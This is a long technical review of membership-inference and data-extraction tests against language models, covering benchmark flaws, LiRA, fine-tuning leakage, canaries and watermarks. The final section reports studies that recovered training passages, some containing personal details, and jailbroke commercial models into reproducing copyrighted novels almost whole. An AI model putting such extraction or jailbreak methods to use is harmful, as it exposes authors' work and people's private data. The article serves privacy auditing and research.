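All the TPRs in the table are at a 5% FPR, and WPMIA's average is 42%. More samples might raise that average, since going from 10 to 100 samples raised WPMIA's AUC on Pythia from 0.68 to 0.84 on WikiMIA's shortest texts.

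Two things in the table are worrying, apart from the question of dates. The first is that SimMIA's result for Claude held up poorly. On the same benchmark, the method identified 51.3% of members in January's paper and 6.2% in September's. The cause is unclear. Yi and Li used a dated snapshot of Claude, so an unannounced change to the model is a less likely explanation than it would be for GPT-5-Chat, where they used a name that can point to different versions.

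The sample was also small. WPMIA set aside seven texts of each kind as context, which left about 113 non-members, so an FPR of 5% means that five or six of them were wrongly flagged as members. That count is compatible with a true FPR from about 1.5% to 10%.

### Membership or age

The members of WikiMIA-25 are at least eight years older than its non-members, compared with six in the original WikiMIA, where counting words was enough to tell members from non-members almost perfectly. Neither paper reports a model-free baseline on WikiMIA-25. This baseline would have cost very little compared with the hosted experiments, and without it nobody can tell how much of the 42% is due to membership.

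SimMIA and WPMIA do not use dates directly, and WPMIA's scores clearly depend on the model being tested. Its AUC ranges from 0.66 for Claude to 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat on the same texts, whereas a blind classifier would give the same result for every model. But a model can predict text about a 2016 event better than text about a 2025 one because it trained on news reports of the earlier event, whether or not the Wikipedia page was in its data. Models may also differ in how well they follow the unusual instruction to supply one word at a time.

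The added context is another possible route for dates to get in. In WikiMIA-25 the known members are old texts and the known non-members are new ones, so WPMIA may partly measure whether a text fits better after writing from 2016 or from 2025. One of Yi and Li's own experiments points this way. They ran SimMIA on the original WikiMIA but took the non-member context from MIMIR's Wikipedia pages, which date from 2020 or earlier. The AUC fell from between 0.70 and 0.75 to between 0.50 and 0.52. Yi and Li conclude that testers should take their context from the same domain as the text. But these were also Wikipedia pages and also non-members, and an obvious difference is that they weren't new. (WikiMIA contains only pages about events, so subject matter may have played a part.)

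Neither paper directly answers the objection about dates, but *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* reports results that could help answer it. When the researchers shuffled the member and non-member contexts, the AUC fell to 0.48, which they take as evidence that WPMIA depends on a meaningful contrast between the two. I don't think this settles much, because shuffling the labels also shuffles the ages of the texts. The better evidence is that WPMIA still reached an AUC of 0.75 when language models wrote both kinds of context, compared with 0.85 for the real texts.

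There are also practical reasons to compare old texts with new ones. Yi and Li point out that companies retire hosted models and replace them with ones trained on newer data, so a benchmark for current models has to keep replacing its non-members with newer texts. Apart from new documents, outsiders have few sources of text that is certainly absent from the training data. The WPMIA paper recommends verified members and non-members where the provider cooperates, and describes old public text and new documents as a practical approximation where it doesn't. Even Duan and colleagues grant that telling members from later texts is "a realistic inference game" with practical uses. For instance, a test that detects a text's age would serve someone who wants to estimate when a model's training data ends.

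### How the same methods score on MIMIR

The strongest argument in the papers is that both methods also work on MIMIR, where members and non-members come from the same sources and period. The WPMIA paper cites this as evidence that its method works beyond data like WikiMIA. On MIMIR, WPMIA's average AUC for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model is 0.73, and SimMIA's is 0.70.

Both papers used the strict version of MIMIR, though, and the word-count classifier of Meeus and colleagues does well on that version too. The table compares the two papers' AUCs with those of the two text-only methods. The last two columns show the simple score, calculated from the model's actual probabilities, under each filter.

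| Source of texts | Word counts, no model | SimMIA | WPMIA | Simple score, strict filter | Simple score, mild filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| General web pages | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| arXiv papers | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Maths problems | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
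| GitHub code | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | not tested |

The text-only methods do best where word counts alone do well, and on biomedical papers they do worse than word counts. They clearly outperform word counts on maths problems and do so by a smaller margin on Wikipedia. These advantages could come from real membership detection, or from differences between old and new texts that word counts miss.

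WPMIA has to estimate the hidden probabilities from text, and this seems to work, because it comes close to the simple score. But under the mild filter, even the true probabilities are almost useless for detecting membership. Some of the drop in performance may be real, because the mild filter leaves in non-members that share long passages with the training data, and those are hard for any test. Neither paper tested its method on the mild version. SaMIA, the older text-only method, scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on it.

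A text-only test can avoid the problem of dates if the tester controls the training. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected texts newer than the models, split them in half, and fine-tuned six models, including GPT-4o, on one half. They then asked each model four multiple-choice questions about every text. The average AUC was 0.87. Since the members and non-members came from the same collections, this is better evidence of membership detection than anything on WikiMIA-25. But the models had just trained on these small datasets, so the result doesn't show that a quiz can detect one book among the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, where a model may know the answers from reviews of the book. The decision rule is also lenient. It labels a text a "member" if the model answers at least two questions correctly, which a model guessing at random among four options would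 do 26% of the time.

### What a flag would be worth

Suppose that WPMIA's average rates are exactly right and carry over to real use. A publisher has 10,000 candidate texts, of which 100 were in the training data. At a TPR of 42% and an FPR of 5%, the test flags 42 of the 100 members and 495 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 42 of the 537 flagged texts, about 8%, were in the data. In general, if a share π of the candidates are members, the share of flagged texts that are members is

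π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When half of the texts are members, as in the experiments, 89% of the texts that the test flags are members. If only one text in a hundred is a member, the same test's flags are correct 12% of the time for GPT-5-Chat, even with its true-positive rate of 67.3%, and about 4% of the time for Claude. For half of the flags to be correct at WPMIA's average true-positive rate, the publisher would need a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, which is far too low to measure with 113 non-members.

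The 8% is probably too optimistic for the novelist. The 5% FPR comes from texts written in 2025. If her book came out in 2016, she needs to know how often the test flags books from that year that were not in the training data, and WikiMIA-25 contains no such texts. In the worst case, the test detects only age and flags old non-members as often as old members. It would then flag 42% of the publisher's non-members too, and 1% of the flagged texts would be members, the same share as before the test. The true figure may be much higher than 1%, but she can't establish it for a closed model without old texts that the provider confirms it left out.

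## A membership test backed by 4,000 trained models

When members and non-members come from the same source and period, most membership scores do little better than guessing. The tests may be poor, or training on one text among millions may change a large model too little for any test to detect. To find out which, researchers need the strongest test they can build and models whose training data they control.

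The scores in the previous section measure how predictable a text is to a model, but not how predictable it would have been if the model had never trained on it. The direct way to find out is to train more models, some with the text and some without. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) used this idea to build the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. LiRA is still one of the strongest membership tests known.

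### How the likelihood ratio attack works

Carlini and colleagues first tested for membership without such a comparison. They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and measured its loss on each image. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so it is low when the model is confident in that answer. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% had been in the training half, slightly worse than guessing. None of the 1% with the highest loss had been. A high loss was therefore good evidence that an image was absent from training, but a low loss often meant only that the image was easy to classify.

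LiRA corrects for this by judging each text against its own history:

1. The tester trains many reference models with the same design and training method as the target. Half of them train on the text in question (the "in" models) and half do not (the "out" models).
2. The tester records each reference model's loss on the text. For a language model, this is the average negative logprob per token.
3. The tester fits one bell curve to the losses of the "in" models and another to the losses of the "out" models. This takes only a mean and a variance for each.
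4. The tester measures the target's loss on the text, ℓ, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

Λ = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ).

In an invented example, the "in" models have an average loss of 2.90 on a text and the "out" models 3.00, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. The target's loss is 2.92, which is 0.4 standard deviations from the "in" average and 1.6 from the "out" average. The likelihood ratio is exp((1.6² − 0.4²)/2), or about 3.3, so this loss is about 3.3 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it did not. If the "in" average were 2.98, the ratio would be only about 1.8.

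The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test using the same loss can find more members at the same false positive rate, but only if the curves match the actual distributions of losses. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the test may fall short of this optimum when the losses don't follow a bell curve.

Training new reference models for every text would be impractical, so the tester trains one set and uses it for all the texts. The tester trains each model on a random half of one large pool, which puts each text in the training data of about half the models. The target also trains on a random half of the pool. Its members and non-members therefore differ only by chance, and a test can't succeed by using dates to tell them apart.

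Even in a favourable setting, LiRA identified a much smaller share of training members for a language model than for image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for 20 passes over half a million sentences. With 256 reference models, LiRA identified 1.4% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 8.4% and 27.6% on two image datasets. The plain loss score identified 0.1%, which is no better than chance.

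### Scaling the test up

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models to run LiRA. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on web text from the public C4 dataset. The largest used about 50 million texts from a pool of 100 million, while earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 100,000 texts.

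They used 128 reference models per attack because adding more barely helped. On a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC was 0.594 with 4 reference models and 0.678 with 64, and going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. A rival method designed to need fewer reference models did better with 4 but reached only 0.658 with 64.

The main experiment imitated ordinary training. Each model trained on its data once, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the same ratio as in most of the 250-document poisoning experiments.

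| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

Both explanations for the earlier failures are partly right. LiRA beats guessing at every size, so a trained model carries some trace of individual texts, and tests that used less compute missed part of it. But the trace is faint, and the AUC never reached 0.7 even with all this computing power and perfect knowledge of how the target was trained.

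Hayes and colleagues had expected the attack's success to stay about the same as models grew, since the training data grew in proportion. When they fixed the data at 8.3 million texts, the attack worked better on larger models at every false positive rate they checked. When they fixed the model at 140 million parameters and varied the data, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 with 50,000 or 10 million. The models in the table differ in both size and amount of training data, so the results need not follow a smooth trend.

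Still, two gradual effects are unlikely to make the AUC fall to 0.547 and then recover to 0.654. The details of training may matter as much as size. After one pass through the same 7 million texts, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.678 in a run planned for one pass and 0.573 in a run planned for ten. The researchers attribute this gap to the learning rate, which differed substantially between the two runs. The gap is about as large as most of the jumps in the table, so the table is a poor basis for predicting the AUC at 100 billion parameters.

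### Texts the model saw often or recently

Repetition had a much clearer effect. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its full dataset. Training the same design twice on half of the data, which kept the total amount of training the same, raised the AUC to 0.744. For the 140-million-parameter model with 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was almost perfect after 13.

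The gain in these averages came mostly at thresholds that allow many false positives. At very low false positive rates, extra passes sometimes made the test less successful, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to make an accusation.

Removing duplicates, which could act like extra passes over the same text, made almost no difference (0.683 before, 0.680 after). But the filter took out only about 4% of C4, so this is weak evidence about a text with hundreds of copies.

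The order of training also mattered. Texts from the end of a run were easier to identify than texts from the beginning, whose effect on the model had more time to fade. Longer texts and texts with unusual words also tended to be easier to identify. A novel's length should therefore help, but an outsider doesn't know when in training the novel was used.

### Why decisions about single texts are unstable

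An AUC of 0.68 summarizes results across millions of texts, but the novelist wants to know about one. To test how reliable the answer is for a single text, Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models, each on a random half of 16.8 million texts. They used each model in turn as the target and the others as reference models, so each text was in the training data of about 64 targets.

They expressed each result as a probability, where 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1, or no evidence either way. The average for texts that were members was 0.543. Results for the same text varied between target models, with an average standard deviation of 0.143. For many texts, the verdict depended on the order of training and on which model the researchers attacked. The novelist could get opposite answers about two models that had both trained on her book.

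The most confident decisions were more accurate. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest ratios for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. The pool contained about 7 million members and 7 million non-members, so a threshold at that point gives a TPR of about 0.01% at an FPR of about 0.004%. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, as in the publisher's case, under 3% of the texts flagged at that threshold would be members.

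*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reached a similar view of LiRA in general. It found the method's results least stable for the highest scores, which an accuser would rely on, and recommended using it to rank texts by risk instead of to identify a few as definite members.

A high score didn't mean that the model could reproduce the text, either. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the same 1,000 texts and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. Even the easiest member to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the passage. LiRA detects a small shift relative to models that never saw the text, and a passage can become slightly more probable while remaining extremely improbable. So a publisher who fails to extract a book's text from a model has not shown that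 the book was absent from the training data.

### Why one text leaves so faint a trace

*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers with five GPT-2 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Training on an image often made a classifier's loss on it reliably low, whatever else was in the training data. Training a language model on a text shifted the average loss on it only slightly, and the loss varied about as much among models trained on the text as among models that weren't.

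The researchers suggest two reasons. Web text repeats itself so much that a model has usually learned most of what a given text contains from similar texts. The loss is also an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them carry no information about membership, which dilutes the signal from the few that do.

### What this says about a hosted model

Nobody outside the provider can run LiRA on a hosted model. The tester would need the model's design, its training method, a large supply of similar data and enough computing power to train dozens of similar models. Dodd and colleagues estimate that training 127 reference models with a billion parameters takes 932 GPU-hours if each trains on about half a million texts. Hayes and colleagues trained models of that size on nearly a hundred times as many texts. On the same assumptions, that would take about 90,000 GPU-hours, or ten years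 on a single GPU. Commercial models are far larger. As of September 2026, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) described retraining as the main obstacle to using such tests for routine audits.

The results are useful to outsiders mainly as an upper limit. Hayes and colleagues argue that weaker, more practical tests could do no better. The text-only tests in the previous section use no reference models, so they should do worse than LiRA in the same setting. Yet one of them had a reported AUC of 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat.

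GPT-5-Chat may be that much easier to test. Wikipedia pages exist in many copies and a developer may train on them several times, and repetition pushed LiRA's own results above 0.9. But the result may also reflect the age gap between the benchmark's members and non-members. When a test that uses little compute does far better on an unknown model than a compute-heavy test does on a known one, it's reasonable to suspect that the first test is measuring something other than membership.

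One of the limit's two weaknesses is scale. The largest model in the study had a billion parameters and trained on about 20 billion tokens, while developers train commercial models on trillions and then post-train them. Larger models leaked more when the data stayed the same, but very large datasets seemed to protect individual texts, and the experiments can't show which effect is stronger in a commercial model.

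The other is that Hayes and colleagues gave LiRA a single number per text. If averaging over tokens hides part of the signal, a test that scores tokens separately might exceed the limit, as might one that uses the model's internal states. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) make one small change to the weights that raises the loss on a text, then measure how the model's internal states respond. They report much better results than earlier tests. But they had fine-tuned their models specifically to memorise the members, and their non-members were facts from after the models' training or questions with false answers, which may be recognisable for reasons unrelated to membership. The method also needs the weights, so a regulator with the provider's cooperation could use it, but a customer could not.

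A cooperative provider can estimate leakage with less compute, because it already knows which texts were members. Dodd and colleagues found that the AUC of the plain loss score, measured on training texts and held-out texts, closely predicted how well LiRA would do against each of their GPT-2 models. For the largest model, this took about 5 GPU-hours instead of 932. The AUC measures how much a model leaks overall and can't show whether a particular book was in the training data.

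### Fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning has the conditions that made LiRA succeed, since the datasets are small and the model often trains on them several times. The fine-tuning text is also the last thing the model trained on. The tester may not have to train any reference models, because the base model can serve as the "out" model.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a test built on this comparison. The test uses only the positions in a text where the fine-tuned model's first guess for the next token is wrong. Training on the text still raises the correct token's probability at these positions, though not enough to make it the first guess. Where the guess is right, both models usually give the correct token a high probability already, so training had little to change. The score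 is the total increase in the correct tokens' logprobs at the wrongly guessed positions, divided by the total decrease. If the changes at four such positions are +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the score is 0.9/0.3, or 3.

The evaluation used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from the same collection of news articles. The results depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA, a very common method that needs less compute, leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

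| Model | TPR at 0.1% FPR, full fine-tuning | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 98.1% | 4.3% |

If one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 91% of flagged texts would be members at the rate for the fully fine-tuned Llama model, compared with 30% at the rate for the LoRA version. In a smaller experiment on GPT-2-XL, the test identified 54.1% of members at a 1% FPR after only one training pass, and 90.2% after three. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, so other settings may protect the data less.

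Fine-tuned models are also vulnerable to other recent tests, though the reported figures are less dramatic. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, slide short windows along a text and count the windows in which the fine-tuned model predicts the words better than the base model does. They count windows instead of averaging because fine-tuning makes a field's jargon much more predictable even in texts the model wasn't trained on, and a few such words can dominate an average. Over eleven datasets, their test had an average AUC of 0.839 and identified 14.6% of members at a 1% FPR, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, start from the idea that a model has little left to learn from a text it has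 already trained on. They put chosen examples in the prompt to imitate further training and estimate how much the model could still improve on the text.

These results matter more to the hospital than to the novelist. If its contractor fine-tuned the model on real patients' messages, someone who already has a message could try to find out whether it was in the training data. The two tests from 2026 need the probability of each token in a text the tester supplies, along with access to the base model or something similar, so as they stand they don't work on a service that returns only generated text. But a contractor who runs an open model on standard serving software may be providing the access these tests need. Chen and colleagues point out that vLLM, a widely used package, can return these probabilities on request. The hospital should ask whether the contractor used LoRA or full fine-tuning,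 how many passes the training made, and whether the service returns probabilities for text the user supplies.

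## Canaries, watermarks and recovered passages as proof of training

If a novelist sues a company for training a model on her book, the judge will want to know how often her test accuses companies that never used it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody outside the company can determine this false positive rate for a closed commercial model, whichever membership test she uses. They do accept as evidence a random string planted in the text before publication (a canary), a watermark, or a long passage recovered from the model.

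### Why nobody outside can measure the false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues treat the accusation as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the company trained the model without the book. To give this an exact meaning, they imagine that the company has collected a dataset that includes the book and then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The tester computes a score T from the finished model f and the book x, and accuses the company if the score falls in a chosen range S. The false positive rate is

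FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], over models f trained without x.

Here the book stays fixed while the model varies. To estimate this rate, the novelist would need many models trained on the company's data without the book, similar to the "out" models in LiRA, but cannot train them.

Researchers usually do the reverse. They keep the one model they have and vary the text, measuring how often the test flags other texts x′ that the model can't have seen:

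Pr[T(f, x′) ∈ S], over texts x′ outside the training data.

The false positive rate (FPR) on other unseen texts is easy to measure, but it can be very different from the FPR for the book in question. In an example from the paper, a model trained without the book gives it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance events in training. Every other unseen text always gets a loss of 1. The tester accuses the company of training on the book when the book's loss is below 0.5. Trying the test on a thousand other unseen texts produces no false alarms, so the estimated FPR is 0. The actual FPR is 50%, because half of all models trained without the book would still give it a loss of 0. The tester has only one model, so they can't tell whether a loss of 0 came from chance or from training on the book.

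### Later texts, matched texts and drafts

The usual choice for x′ is text written after the model's training cutoff. Apart from the problem of the odd model, this introduces the distribution shift that undermined WikiMIA. Zhang and colleagues go further than WikiMIA's critics, arguing that even a much better attack would be useless as proof because nobody could show how well it works on the model in dispute.

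Other researchers have tried to remove the difference by "debiasing" the comparison, for instance by taking candidate members from just before the cut-off date and non-members from just after it. This can work for a source that publishes steadily, such as a newspaper, but only for articles published within a few weeks of the cut-off, so it can't help with a novel from 2016. The official cut-off date may also be wrong, in which case some supposed non-members are members. Even if the date is right, a company whose data ends in April 2023 may have last copied a particular newspaper in 2022. The newspaper would then test articles from early 2023 that weren't in the training data and leave out the older ones that were.

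A third proposal, from Maini and colleagues' work on dataset inference, is to compare the published text with the author's unpublished drafts. The drafts can't be in the training data because the author held them back, and she could have published any of them instead. However, a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and a model may assign it a higher probability for that reason alone.

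A more serious problem is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A company then trains a model on web text after removing every excerpt from the books. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published version than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because everything else written about the books uses the published name. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web and training the model again.

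### Dataset inference after the objection

Dataset inference pools many weak membership scores. The tester computes several scores for each text in the author's collection and for each text in a held-out set that the model can't have seen, combines them into one number per text, and checks whether the two sets' averages differ. A difference too small to show whether the model was trained on one text can be statistically significant over a thousand texts, but so can a difference that has nothing to do with membership.

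*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 1,400 posts by a single blogger. The researchers shuffled the posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them, and then ran dataset inference on posts the model had never seen, using other unseen posts as the held-out set. In all five runs, the method wrongly identified the unseen posts as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true.) Yet the two sets were so alike that a classifier could separate them with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59. The researchers attribute the false positives to each post having its own subject and vocabulary, which means two random sets of posts never match exactly.

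They also point out that a dishonest author could deliberately supply a mismatched held-out set. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that someone who can get poisoned text into the training data can push the accuracy of membership tests on chosen texts well below random guessing.

Zhao and colleagues propose a repair that replaces the held-out set with synthetic text. They train a language model on the author's writing and use it to generate new endings for her passages. They train two classifiers to tell the real endings from the synthetic ones. The first is given only the text, while the second is also given the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does better, the scores must contain information that isn't in the text, and the method reports membership. On the blog posts, the p-value was 0.01 for members and 0.13 for non-members. On 16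 kinds of text from the Pile, the method gave the right answer every time at the usual threshold of 0.05, although four of the 16 non-member sets came close to it, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09.

This corrects for differences in style but not for the effects of publication. A model trained on many quotations from a famous novel will assign higher probability to the real endings than to the synthetic ones, and a classifier given only the text can't adjust for that. The experiments also used models with known training data, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a low false positive rate on such models doesn't carry over to a commercial one.

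The method also needs token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by fine-tuning the model on the suspect texts and measuring how much its written answers change, because texts from its original training data should cause a larger change. This method still needs a held-out set that the model has certainly never been trained on.

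### A string drawn at random

The proposal to use drafts fails because drafts are not random samples and because people react to what an author publishes. A canary avoids both problems. Before putting an article online, a news publisher draws a string x at random from a set X and places it in the page. The string is meaningless, so nobody will quote it or write about it. Later, the publisher has the model score how predictable each string in X is, and accuses the company of training on the article if x is among the k most predictable.

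The false positive rate of this test follows from a short argument. Suppose the company did not train on the canary. The model then doesn't depend on which string the publisher drew. Take any such model and sort the strings by its scores. At most k of them can occupy the first k places, and each string in X had the same chance of being the one drawn, so the chance that x is among those k is at most k divided by the number of strings. This holds for every model that training could have produced, so it also holds on average over all of them:

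FPR ≤ k / |X|.

This test doesn't require training a second model or knowing anything about the first. The odd model from the earlier example is not a problem either, because if X contains a thousand strings and the model behaves strangely on one of them, the publisher had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing that string.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a random nine-digit identifier on each article, which gives a billion possible strings.

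| Accuse if the true identifier ranks among the first | FPR at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 |

Scoring a billion strings would be far too expensive, but the publisher can compare the true identifier with a random sample of the alternatives. If the test requires the true identifier to rank above all 999 sampled alternatives, its false positive rate is at most 1 in 1,000. This limit applies to each test separately, so a publisher who checks a thousand articles at a limit of 1% should expect up to ten to pass by chance.

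The guarantee holds only if the publisher drew the string at random and recorded it before the company collected the page. A judge would need evidence of both, because the publisher could otherwise search afterwards for strings to which the model assigns high probability and claim one of them. The guarantee also covers only false positives, so the test may still miss a company that did train on the article.

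A canary test can fail to detect training for several reasons. The canary has to be in place before the text is collected, so the method can't be used for a book that is already in circulation. It also has to survive the developer's processing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a string hidden in a page's code, but software that keeps only the visible text would remove it. Quality filters may remove strings that look like gibberish, and a model that rewrites web text before training would probably drop them too. The model then has to remember the string. Repeating it on many pages should help, but deduplication removes repeated text. Finally, ranking requires the model's score for text that the publisher supplies, and the best-known commercial services don't provide that score.

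Models may memorize planted signals well enough for tests to detect them, even with little repetition. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compared planted signals with ordinary training text in the same model. One planted signal was a rare token added to a conversation that appeared once in the data. The tests designed for planted signals worked, while a standard loss test found nothing on ordinary text repeated so few times.

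*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that survive rewriting and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing. They survive because some of them steer the topic of the text. That weakens the guarantee, since other writers might pick up a canary that has meaning. An AUC of 0.86 also falls far short of the one-in-a-thousand error rate that a random string can offer.

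### Watermarks and private copies

A watermark spreads the random choice across the whole text. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a language model that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In their example, a passage contains 28 green tokens where a human writer would be expected to use about 9, and a count that high would occur by chance about 7 times in 10^14. A model trained on watermarked text picks up a weaker form of the same preference, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a tester can detect it when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. That is a modest share of a fine-tuning dataset, but far more than any one publisher could supply for pretraining on trillions of tokens.

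Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, get by with much less text because they know which documents to test. An author has a language model rephrase each document several times, each time with a different watermark key, then publishes one version chosen at random and keeps the others private. To test a model, she computes for each document

d = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions.

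If the model never saw the public version, d should be zero on average. If it did, d should tend to be negative, because the public version has become easier to predict. The evidence is summed up in

t = mean of d / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of documents. In an invented example, the mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 3. With 100 documents, t is about −0.67, which would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. With 900 documents, t is −2, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

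STAMP was tested on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which was trained further on 6.7 billion tokens of text containing four watermarked sets of exam-style questions. Each question appeared once, and each set made up less than 0.001% of the text. STAMP detected all four sets, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007. Dataset inference detected two at best, and ordinary membership scores were no better than guessing. STAMP also detected 44 posts from a newsletter (p = 0.0024) and the abstracts of 500 research papers (p < 10⁻¹¹).

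The checks for false alarms are unusually good. The researchers ran the test on the original Pythia model, which had seen none of the watermarked texts. They also ran it on the further-trained model using different documents with the same public watermark, to make sure that training had not simply biased the model toward that key. None of these 12 tests gave a p-value below 0.05, and the lowest was 0.07.

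Maini also worked on the original proposal for dataset inference. In this paper, Rastogi and colleagues reply to the objection about publication by arguing that the private versions mean the same as the public one, so reviews and discussions of a document should make all the versions equally more familiar to a model. This argument is convincing when people discuss a document in their own words, but weaker when they quote it, because a quotation repeats only the public wording. The test might flag a model that trained only on quotations as having trained on the document, although such a model did train on some of the author's sentences.

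STAMP needs token probabilities, and the author must apply it before publication. It also requires her to publish a machine's rewording of her work. When researchers reviewed rewordings of their own abstracts, they found 28 of 40 acceptable or better and wanted minor edits to another 11. Rewording might be acceptable for exam questions or product descriptions, but few novelists would agree to it.

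### Passages recovered from commercial models

For a book that is already in print, the remaining option is to get the model to reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. If a model produces the exact text x in response to a prompt, it has placed x first among all the texts that could plausibly have followed. Let P be the set of prompts the tester tries and U the set of plausible continuations. If the continuations are about equally likely for a model that never saw x, then

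FPR ≲ |P| / |U|.

Suppose, conservatively, that a writer has only two reasonable choices for each token. A 50-token passage then has 2^50, or about 10^15, plausible versions, and a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a one in 100 billion chance of getting the right one by luck. This is a rough argument, not a guarantee like the one for canaries, because nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly and they are never equally likely. It works well for long, distinctive passages and badly for predictable text, such as an alphabetical list of countries.

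In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared news articles written after the largest public training datasets were collected. Apart from quotations, no two articles shared a run of more than 25 tokens, so the researchers doubled that figure to be safe and set a minimum match length of 50 tokens. They then recovered more than 10,000 different passages from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, for $200 in query fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others came from novels, poems and research papers, and about 17% of the outputs they checked contained personal details.

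The researchers had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they counted a passage only if it also appeared in nine terabytes of public web text. For 494 of the outputs, this automatic check found 70 matches, while searching the web by hand found 150. They told OpenAI about the weakness in August 2023 and published after 90 days.

Those passages were whatever the model happened to produce, but a plaintiff needs passages from a particular work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 chosen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a sentence or so from a book's opening and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that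 came in the same order as in the book. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

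The researchers warn against using these results to rank the models, because they tuned the settings separately for each one. They also recovered at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude.

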